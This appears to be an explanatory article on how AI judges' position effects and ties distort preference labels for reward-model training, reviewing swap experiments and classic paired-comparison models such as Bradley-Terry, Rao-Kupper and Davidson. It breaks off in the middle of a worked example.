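# Statistical models for order effects and ties in AI preference labels

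## AI preference labels and the problems of order and ties

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect many such labels and train language models on them to produce the kind of response the labels favour. At first, people supplied the labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a conversational assistant partly on labels that another language model had produced. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) later compared AI labels with human labels directly. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels over summaries from the same model before that training 71% of the time. The figure for human labels was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

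A language model used to compare two responses is called an AI judge. Its answer can change when the two responses swap places in the prompt, and it may not pick a winner. Most labelling pipelines handle both problems with a simple rule, such as recording a tie whenever the two orders give different answers. Statisticians who rate chess players or analyse tastings have long faced similar problems, because White moves first, many games end in draws, and a taster has to try one sample before the other. They extended their paired-comparison models to account for order and ties. It is an open question whether these models would work better for AI labels than the simple rules do.

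### From two responses to a reward model

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example of the whole labeling process. Asked about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-3.5 (answer i) and Vicuna-13B (answer j) gave rather similar lists of advice on greetings, business cards, gifts and dining. The judge, GPT-4, received the question, both answers, and instructions to weigh factors such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with one of three codes: the first answer is better, the second is better, or a tie. GPT-4 was also instructed not to let the order of the answers influence it.

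When i was in the first slot, GPT-4 judged it more detailed and picked it. A verdict is one such answer by the judge, for one pair in one order. Zheng and colleagues used verdicts to compare chatbots, but a training pipeline can also turn them into preference labels. The simplest label stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. Lee and colleagues had their judge answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probability it gave to each, so the label became a pair of fractions such as 0.6 and 0.4.

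Current pipelines handle order and ties differently. *FinTrace* (2026), which trains models to use financial tools, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare a model's attempt with a reference solution once, in random order. The pipeline kept only the pairs in which the reference won and discarded ties. Random order balances position bias on average but does not remove it from any single verdict. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a judge scored each response alone from 1 to 10, which avoids order effects, and the best response was then paired with the worst. Scoring responses separately can still produce ties. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues had three judges rate responses singly on a five-point scale, and two or more responses shared the top score in 60–66% of prompts.

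To get from labels on particular pairs to a score for any response, a pipeline needs a model of how the labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score s and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, and large positive numbers come close to 1. Its inverse gives the log-odds of a probability p, log(p / (1 − p)). In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that i beats j are i's score minus j's. If i has score 1.2 and j has score 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the odds that i wins are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, and the probability is 0.69. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton,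 Tawn and Firth, 2023), Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

A reward model is a neural network that supplies these scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, and attach a part that returns a single number r for a prompt and a response. Training then minimises, over all labelled pairs, the loss

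−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where w is the winner and l the loser. If the reward model currently gives i a reward of 1.2 and j a reward of 0.4, a label that names i the winner costs 0.37. A label that names j the winner costs 1.17, and it also pushes the two rewards more than twice as hard. For a fractional label the loss is the weighted average of the two costs, and it is smallest when σ(r_i − r_j) equals the fraction. A label of 0.6 for i thus asks for a reward difference of about 0.41. Once trained, the reward model grades new responses while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher grades, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

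Direct preference optimization (DPO) defines a response's reward without a separate reward model, as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. It applies the same loss to the difference between two such rewards, so it relies equally on the Bradley-Terry model.

In both methods, the score depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the position of the response when the judge compared it. If position affected the judge's verdict, training counts that effect as a difference in quality between the responses.

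### Position effects, ties and inconsistent pairs

When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 the two etiquette answers in the opposite order, it picked j instead. Its explanation was again that the chosen answer was more detailed. Calling this "position bias" would combine three different things that need separate names.

A position effect is a property of a judge: a systematic pull towards one slot, whatever stands there. A tie is a single verdict, in which the judge expresses no preference. An inconsistent pair is a pattern in two verdicts, where the judge picks i in one order and j in the other. The etiquette answers form an inconsistent pair, and neither verdict was a tie. A judge that answers "tie" in both orders is perfectly consistent. A judge with a strong position effect can also be consistent, on pairs where one response is so much better that the slot cannot outweigh it. (There is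 an in-between case, a winner in one order and a tie in the other. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) files it together with reversals as "order-sensitive"; in the terms used here it is not an inconsistent pair.)

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let d be the quality gap: the log-odds with which the judge would prefer i to j if position had no influence. Let b be the position effect: the amount that the first slot adds to the log-odds of whichever response stands in it. For a judge that must pick a winner,

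P(judge picks i when i is first) = σ(d + b)

P(judge picks i when i is second) = σ(d − b).

With d = 0.8 and b = 1, the judge picks i 86% of the time when it is in the first slot and 45% of the time when it is in the second. Across the two orders, the judge is therefore most likely to pick whichever answer comes first both times, as it did with the etiquette answers.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this position term to the Bradley-Terry model. It counts a tie as half a win for each response, so the same formulas cover three-way verdicts; other models give ties their own parameter. It also splits d into two factors: the judge's sensitivity (how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality) and the difference between the scores.

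Log-odds are hard to picture, so a second measure of the order effect is useful. Let D be the net first-slot preference, the probability of picking the first slot minus the probability of picking the second when the two responses are equally good. Setting d = 0 gives D = σ(b) − σ(−b) = tanh(b/2). A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and b of about 2.2. Both D and b are negative for a judge that favours the second slot. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response more than 60% of the time when the order was randomised, while people did so almost exactly half the time on the same data.

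Swapping the two responses separates the preference for a response, d, from the preference for a slot, b, because the swap reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged. The log-odds of choosing the first slot are d + b in one order and −d + b in the other, so half their sum is b and half their difference is d. Gondara and colleagues applied this arithmetic to verdicts coded from −2 to +2. They also checked it by giving judges two copies of the same response, for which d is zero and a tie is the only sensible verdict. Two of their three judges nearly always returned a tie. The third did so less than half the time and otherwise leaned clearly towards the first slot.

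### Where contradictions come from

An inconsistent pair does not by itself reveal a position effect. At least three causes can produce one, and they call for different labels.

Position is the obvious cause of inconsistent verdicts. If d = 1, a fairly clear advantage for i, and b = 3, the judge picks i 98% of the time when i is in the first slot and 12% of the time when it is in the second. If the two verdicts are independent, the pair is inconsistent 87% of the time. The advantage of i still affects the verdicts, but the slot has a larger effect.

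Random noise also causes contradictions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a judge with low sensitivity may have d = 0.2 on a pair whose difference a careful reader would notice. If b = 0, the judge picks i 55% of the time in either order, so about half of all swaps produce a contradiction. Judging the pair twice in the same order would produce contradictions just as often.

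A sharp judge comparing two almost equally good answers may also have d = 0.2, and its verdicts will then contradict each other as often as a dull judge's. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose nearly equal pairs, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and asked for 50 verdicts on each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The order was random in every trial, so this figure combines noise with the effect of position. Two contradictory verdicts can't show whether the judge is dull or the pair is even, which matters for labelling because "tie" is about right for an even pair but wrong when a dull judge misses a real difference.

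Larger samples can partly separate position effects from noise. If a judge with no position effect picks i with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this bound to argue that the 55.4% reversal rate they observed cannot be noise alone. Repeating the comparison in the same order is a more direct check. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested judges of edited images this way and found that swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, while repetition reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. Position therefore explains most of the contradictions, at least for the worst of those judges.

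### Cleaning or modelling

Three rules for handling swapped verdicts recur in practice.

- Swap-and-draw: judge both orders and record a tie unless the same response wins twice.
- Swap-and-drop: judge both orders and delete inconsistent pairs.
- Swap-and-average: judge both orders and store the mean preference as a fractional label.

Swap-and-draw labels the etiquette pair a tie, and swap-and-drop discards it. Swap-and-average gives it a label of one half if the pipeline has only verdicts. If the pipeline has probabilities, say 0.9 for i in one order and 0.3 in the other, the label is their average, 0.6. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random when the orders disagree.

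Zheng and colleagues described swap-and-draw as the conservative choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives a decent reason to distrust contradictory verdicts. Four judges' verdicts from a single order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order left the verdict unchanged, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it changed the verdict, which is no better than guessing.

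Soon after the rule appeared, *JudgeLM* (2023) called it a compromise that ignores the underlying bias and does not make the judge more reliable. Later evidence suggests that the rule also discards useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining the orders for a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Picking a verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, with half credit for ties. Combining the probabilities first and then picking a winner gave 73.1%. The two methods are equally accurate on pairs where the orders agree, so the gain came from pairs where they disagreed. This is compatible with the near-chance figures in *Will the Judge Flip?*, since a verdict without its probability can be uninformative on a pair even when the combined probabilities favor the better response.

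Modelling would replace the rule for interpreting each contradiction with an estimate. The analyst fits b for the judge and d for the responses to all the verdicts at once, perhaps with a parameter for ties, and attributes as many contradictions to position as the fitted effect can explain. This requires an assumption about how position works. The simplest version uses the same b for every pair a judge sees, which may be wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no net pull towards either slot on its controlled pairs, although the judges reversed some verdicts after a swap. Noise or near-equal quality could explain those reversals, but so could a pull towards the first slot on some prompts and the second on others, which a single b would average out.

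When two bare verdicts on a single pair contradict each other, a strong position effect explains them about as well as an even match does. Only the judge's record on many other pairs can distinguish the two explanations, and that record has to include the order in which the responses were shown. Liu and colleagues point out in *OSCAR* that relabelling each comparison by its winner erases the slot information needed to estimate b. The simplest pipelines keep only the winner and loser of each comparison.

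## Experiments that swap the order of responses shown to AI judges

The most direct way to measure a position effect is to give one judge the same pair twice, change nothing but the order, and count how often the verdict follows the response and how often it follows the slot. (*OSCAR* and *DIAL* (2026) instead estimate the effect by fitting a statistical model to many verdicts.)

Zheng and colleagues ran an early swap experiment in 2023. For each opening question in MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, they called GPT-3.5 twice to get two similar answers and showed them in both orders to three judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first slot on 30.0% of pairs and the second on 5.0%, while Claude-v1's favoured the first on 75.0% and never the second. The test was hard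 because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

In the same year Peiyi Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that judgments from the two orders conflicted less often when the two responses' scores were further apart. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, cite that finding and look for the same pattern in judges that compare responses directly. They also check how often a judge changes its answer when the order stays the same, which Zheng and colleagues' percentages don't show. (The 2026 work also titled *Judging the Judges* is a different study.)

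### Repeating the same order

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software design benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with human work on 14 criteria. The researchers gave each judge three scores.

- Repetition stability: show the judge the same pair in the same order three times, and take the share of its most common answer.
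- Position consistency: the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response in both orders.
- Preference fairness: the direction of the inconsistent pairs, from −1 (the first slot wins every time) through 0 to +1 (the second slot wins every time).

Suppose the first slot wins in both orders on F pairs, and the second slot does on S pairs. The formula for preference fairness multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtracts, which gives S²/(S+F) − F²/(S+F) = S − F. After rescaling, the score is close to S − F divided by the number of pairs, which is the net first-slot preference with its sign reversed, averaged over the whole benchmark. It will usually be smaller in magnitude than D, because many benchmark pairs have a clear winner.

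With three trials and two options, a judge that tossed a coin would have an average repetition stability of 0.75, so 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. If the stability is R, two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2(1 − R), or somewhat less if the judge can also call a tie. This probability can be compared with the share of pairs on which a swap changes the result.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
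|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

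On MT-Bench, two runs of GPT-4 with the responses in the same order would disagree about 6% of the time, while swapping the order changed the result on 18% of pairs. The corresponding figures are 10% and 30% for Claude-3-Opus, and roughly zero and 24% for GPT-4o. Random variation between runs therefore explains only a minority of the changes these judges made after a swap, although the comparison is approximate because Shi and colleagues repeated only a sample of the pairs. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, because its stability across repeated runs on MT-Bench equals what coin tosses would produce. However, a quarter of its outputs were unusable, which may have lowered its stability score.

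The DevBench columns are harder to reconcile with a simple model. Claude-3-Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of pairs there, and in nearly all of those it favored the second slot. Llama-4-Scout, one of seven extra judges in the appendix, fell from 79% consistency on MT-Bench to 12% on DevBench, even though its stability on DevBench was 0.98. A judge's position effect can evidently be small on one kind of task and very large on another, so an estimate of b from chat answers may be useless for software designs. The prompts also differed. The main text allows ties on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, while the appendix has it the other way round, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the task rather than the answer format.

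### How consistency depends on the quality gap

Shi and colleagues found that every judge was more consistent when the quality gap was wider. They measured this gap as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side.

Part of the pattern follows from how they measure the gap. An inconsistent judgment counts as half a win for each response, so a judge that is inconsistent on every pair produces a win rate of exactly one half and a measured gap of zero, however different the responses really are. More generally, the measured gap can never exceed half the consistency, so large gaps with low consistency cannot appear on the plot.

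In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) also found that judges were usually most consistent when comparing the two models furthest apart on public leaderboards. Consistency therefore probably does depend on the quality gap, but the slope of Shi and colleagues' curves is not a reliable measure of how strongly. Shi and colleagues also note many exceptions. In their regressions on DevBench, the identity of the judge explained far more of the variation in consistency than the quality gap did, while on MT-Bench the two mattered about equally.

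A judge's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, can also help predict whether swapping the responses will reverse its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained linear classifiers on four judges' activations. Using activations from only one order, the classifiers predicted reversals better than a baseline without activations. A pipeline could perhaps use these predictions to choose which pairs to judge again in the swapped order.

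### Judges of 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 17 judges, including several models from early 2026, by repeating comparisons and swapping the order of responses. Swapping the order changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, but the rates varied widely.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
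|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

On JudgeBench, individual repeat runs of Qwen 3 8B differed from the judge's own majority verdict only 1.3% of the time, so noise explains almost none of its 36.7% reversal rate. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its majority verdict 1.4% of the time and had a reversal rate of 2.2%, so position could have had only a small effect.

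However, Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, so the model always took its most probable word. Repeated runs then almost always agree, even if the judge's probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. When the order is swapped, such a judge changes its verdict on every pair whose quality gap is smaller than its position effect, which may be tiny. Shi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the model picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so high stability in their data is stronger evidence that the judge's probabilities were far from even. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, and the results might differ with it switched on.

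They point to two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated but still have a "position bias" above 0.10. This score is the distance between the first slot's share of verdicts and one half. Qwen 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, 0.192, is too large to reflect slot preference alone. If a judge always picks a winner, each consistent pair adds one verdict for each slot, so the score cannot exceed half the reversal rate, or about 0.095 here. Ties probably account for the rest, because every tie lowers the first slot's share. The contrast between how rarely verdicts change on repeats and how often they reverse when the order is swapped does not depend on this score.

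*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes in more detail. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs in seven languages on five criteria, with ties allowed. Across judges, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The response shown first won in both orders in 15.0% of cases, and the response shown second did so in 4.2%. By subtraction, judges picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other in about 16% of cases. Nearly half of the changed verdicts were therefore not inconsistent pairs as defined here, though swap-and-draw would still record them as ties.

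A judge with little overall preference for either slot can still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. Qwen3-32B chose the first slot in both orders in 4.9% of cases and the second in 5.7%, yet only 68.1% of its verdicts stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 was similarly balanced but kept 87.4% of its verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues collected one answer per order, so we can't tell from their data how much of Qwen3-32B's inconsistency was noise. The preference for the first slot also varied with the question, from +0.20 for relevance to +0.06 for naturalness on a scale from −1 to +1.

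A judge can favor different slots on different datasets. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first slot in *PRIMEAPE*, and Yagubyan found the same on 21 of 29 questions. But when the judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on only 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. A correction for GPT-4o-mini learned from a dataset with one lean would make its verdicts worse on a dataset with the opposite lean.

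Order can still affect the verdict when AI judges reason first, at least in legal cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the order in which judges read two parties' arguments. Some reasoning models tended to favour the party presented first and others the party presented second, and individual decisions changed by more than these steady preferences could explain.

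### Identical responses, neutral labels and instructions

When a judge must choose between two copies of the same response, its choice can reflect only a position effect or noise. Sensory researchers give tasters identical samples for a similar reason. Most published tests on AI judges allow a tie, which changes what they measure, because a judge can easily detect that two texts match and return a tie instead of choosing by position. Zheng and colleagues report that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers, although they showed strong position preferences when the answers were only similar. Gondara and colleagues' third judge was the exception, as it leaned towards the first position even on exact copies. A forced choice between paraphrases of equal quality would be a better test of D, but researchers would have to establish that the quality is equal.

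A judge may also respond to a slot's label rather than its position. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's preference for the first slot fell from 75.0% of pairs to 11.2%, and its preference for the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its apparent position effect was therefore a preference for the label "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), order itself affected a Qwen model that chose among several images. The model picked the first-presented image 51.8% of the time even when the labels were arbitrary two-character codes, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even split.

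Telling the judge to be fair is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. Zheng and colleagues' prompt included such an instruction, and GPT-4 still failed on 35% of their similar pairs. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested the effect of the instruction. Eight models together chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", a prompt to avoid any position bias raised the share of second-slot choices by more than 5 percentage points. The effect differed under other labels, and in one set-up that had been more balanced without the instruction, option A's share fell to only 26.6%. Padolsey does not say whether the paired responses were equally good, but that matters less when comparing two prompts on the same material. Because b depends on the prompt as well as the judge, it needs to be measured again whenever the wording changes.

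### Cycles across three pairs

A judge can also be inconsistent across three responses, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than itself. A strong position effect alone can create such a cycle. This happens if the judge always picks the response shown first and the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A.

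Xu and colleagues looked for cycles on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a common test set for chatbots. They averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They called a triple of responses non-transitive if no ranking, even one with ties, fitted its three outcomes. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21–23% in every case.

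Most of these triples are not true cycles. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, the rate for the three close models fell from 8.5% to 2.9% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and from 20.9% to 2.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position, so its averages clustered around one half and became ties. A cleaning rule that turns near-even pairs into ties can break transitivity even when a judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0, then A beats B with probability 0.52 and B beats C with the same probability, so both pairs count as ties. But A beats C with probability 0.54, which counts as a win.

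To see how position bias affects non-transitivity, Xu and colleagues separated out the instructions for which swapping the order of responses left the results of all three comparisons unchanged. For GPT-4-Turbo and the three close models, only one of these 217 instructions was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. They conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not its only cause.

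The contrast does not prove that position caused the 67. Close calls make both swap reversals and non-transitive triples more likely, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. If b were the same for every pair, averaging the two orders would always leave the better response above one half, and no true cycle could survive. The cycles that remain must therefore come from noise, a position effect that differs from pair to pair, or a judge that weighs different qualities in different comparisons.

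Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders, instead of showing each pair in one random order, reduced its non-transitive cases by 17–44% among the instructions that failed the swap test. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cases rose slightly. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first increased the number of instructions that passed the swap test from 217 to 301, but it also increased the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. When GPT-4-Turbo could also declare ties, 210 instructions passed. A change that makes verdicts more stable under swaps can therefore make them harder to fit with a single score per response.

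Averages over many instructions are much more consistent. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of 20 models when they used both orders and called the judge twice in each. When they called it once, in a random order, they found at least one cycle. This is reassuring for leaderboards, which use such averages, but less so for training labels, each of which concerns a single pair.

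### Stable verdicts and correct labels

Swapping the order of the responses can show that an AI judge's verdict is unstable, and repeating the comparisons shows whether noise is enough to explain the instability. Determining which label is right requires an outside standard.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. JudgeBench has known correct answers, and on it the steadiest judges in Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the most accurate, choosing the correct answer about 96% of the time. Stability and accuracy were less closely related among the other judges. GPT-5.4 reversed fewer verdicts than MiniMax M2.7 (10.5% against 15.6%) but was less accurate (81% against 87%).

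On matters of taste, a judge can give consistent verdicts when the order is swapped and still often disagree with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts after the swap but matched the human label only 61.0% of the time. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, in most cases because the judges chose a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured the longer response more often than people did. Swapping the order doesn't change the length of either response, so a judge that always picked the longer one would pass every swap test.

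## Paired-comparison models with terms for ties and order

A swap experiment produces counts of reversals and ties. To estimate a quality gap, a position effect and a tendency to call ties from those counts, an analyst needs a model that gives each of the three possible verdicts a probability. Statisticians developed the standard models between 1967 and 1988 for tastings and contests. All of them extend the Bradley-Terry model by adding a parameter for ties, a parameter for order, or both. The quality gap is d = s_i − s_j.

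### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that some judges can't perceive a small difference and so have no real preference to report. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes the mechanism behind their formula. The judge estimates d with a random error and declares a tie if the estimate falls between −α and α. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve whose cumulative probabilities are given by σ), then

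P(i wins) = σ(d − α)

P(j wins) = σ(−d − α)

and a tie has whatever probability remains. With α = 0 there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry again. Two equally good responses tie with probability tanh(α/2), so a threshold of 0.69 makes a third of such verdicts ties. With that threshold and a gap of 0.8, i wins 53% of the time, j wins 18% and the judge calls a tie 29% of the time.

Glenn and David had proposed the same threshold in 1960 with normally distributed errors, and their version is the closest to the models used in tasting research. Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that adding more thresholds extends the model to finer scales, such as one that separates strong from mild preferences.

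### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If a tie counts as one more option, allowing ties should leave the odds of i winning rather than j at e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The axiom does not determine how common ties are, so Davidson added a second assumption: the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities,

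P(tie) = ν √(P(i wins) × P(j wins)).

The model follows in two lines. Write P(i wins) = c·e^(d/2) and P(j wins) = c·e^(−d/2), which gives the ratio e^d that the axiom requires. Their geometric mean is c, so a tie has probability νc, and the three outcomes have odds

i wins : j wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν.

Responses of equal strength tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is one third when ν = 1. With ν = 1 and d = 0.8, the odds of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are 1.49 : 0.67 : 1, which give probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%.

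In this model a tie lies halfway between a loss and a win. The log-odds of a win against a tie are d/2 − log ν, and those of a tie against a loss are d/2 + log ν, so each includes half of the gap d. Davidson called 1/ν an index of discrimination because a judge that can tell similar items apart will call few ties.

Definitions of ν differ by a factor of 2. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the tie term with 2ν where most statisticians write ν. They assume that equal items tie half the time, so they set ν to 1, which corresponds to ν = 2 in the convention used here. Using a value from one convention in the other's formula gives the wrong tie rate.

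### How the two models differ

The table uses α = 0.69 and ν = 1, so that both models give equal responses a one-third chance of a tie.

| Gap d | Model | i wins | Tie | j wins | Wins of i per win of j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Rao-Kupper | 53% | 29% | 18% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | Davidson | 47% | 32% | 21% | 2.2 |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 91% | 7% | 2% | 37 |
| 3 | Davidson | 79% | 18% | 4% | 20 |

In Davidson's model, the ratio in the last column is e^d for any value of ν. In the Rao-Kupper model, it also depends on the threshold. If a judge calls more ties on the same pair, the stronger item wins a larger share of the remaining verdicts, because raising the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker item's wins into ties.

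If Davidson's model is right, a pipeline that deletes ties and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the rest loses data but still estimates the correct gap. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, the pipeline overestimates the gap. In the first row of the table, it would estimate a gap of 1.05 instead of 0.8.

The models also give different tie probabilities for pairs of very unequal responses. As the gap d grows large, the tie probability shrinks like e^(−d) under Rao-Kupper but only like e^(−d/2) under Davidson. Davidson's model will therefore fit better when a judge sometimes calls a tie on such pairs, perhaps because it missed an error.

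Choosing between Davidson's model and the Rao-Kupper model requires data on several pairs of items, with different gaps and the same tie parameter, because both models can fit a single pair exactly. Cattelan gives data on 303 Vienna students who chose between universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, and 26 students had no preference. Davidson's model reproduces these counts exactly with d = 0.71 and ν = 0.20, and the Rao-Kupper model does so with d = 0.65 and α = 0.19.

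The data can also show that both models are wrong. Students preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona by 144 to 134, with 25 undecided, and Barcelona to Milan by 132 to 104, with 67 undecided. Both models predict slightly more ties for the more even pair, St. Gallen and Barcelona, but it had fewer than half as many as the other. Something other than the gap in strength evidently made students indifferent between Milan and Barcelona. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes an extension that gives each item its own tendency to tie. This could account for part of such a pattern, but it adds one parameter per item.

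### Adding the order of presentation

Davidson and Beaver (1977) represented an order effect by multiplying the first item's strength, e^s, by e^b. This adds b to the log-odds, just as the position effect does for a judge that must pick a winner.

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the widely used R package BradleyTerry2, includes a baseball example in which playing at home takes the place of being in the first slot. The estimate of b for seven teams is 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Two equal teams would each win about 57% of their home games against each other.

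Order and ties can share one model. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits the combination to David (1988), although Butler and Whelan say that Davidson and Beaver had already shown how to do it. In David's version the odds when i is first are

i wins : j wins : tie = e^((d+b)/2) : e^(−(d+b)/2) : ν,

and when i is second, d − b replaces d + b. (Glickman's α for the advantage of the white pieces is twice b.) Davidson and Beaver's version attaches the whole of b to the first item instead of half to each. This changes nothing except the meaning of ν, which is larger by a factor of e^(b/2). The difference would still mislead someone comparing the ν of two judges with different position effects.

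With a gap of d = 0.8, a position effect of b = 1 and a tie parameter of ν = 1, i wins 64% of the time when it is in the first slot, j wins 11% and 26% of verdicts are ties. When i is in the second slot, it wins 30%, j wins 37% and 33% are ties. If we leave out the ties, i wins 86% of the remaining verdicts when it is first and 45% when it is second, the same as when a judge with the same d and b must pick a winner.

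The tie rate changes with the order because the position effect can offset a difference in quality. A tie is most likely when the first response is worse by exactly b, the advantage it gets from its position. If a judge has a strong position effect, a tie in one order is therefore weak evidence that the two responses are equally good, since the second may be better.

*Paired comparisons with ties* reports that Matthews and Morris (1995) applied Davidson and Beaver's model to pain relief from four anaesthetic creams, two of them placebos, where the order of application could matter.

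### Six verdicts worked by hand

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three responses, A, B and C, once in each order. For each comparison, let u be the first response's score minus the second's, plus the order term b. A higher u makes the judge more likely to prefer the first response.

| First slot | Second slot | Verdict | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | s_A − s_B + b |
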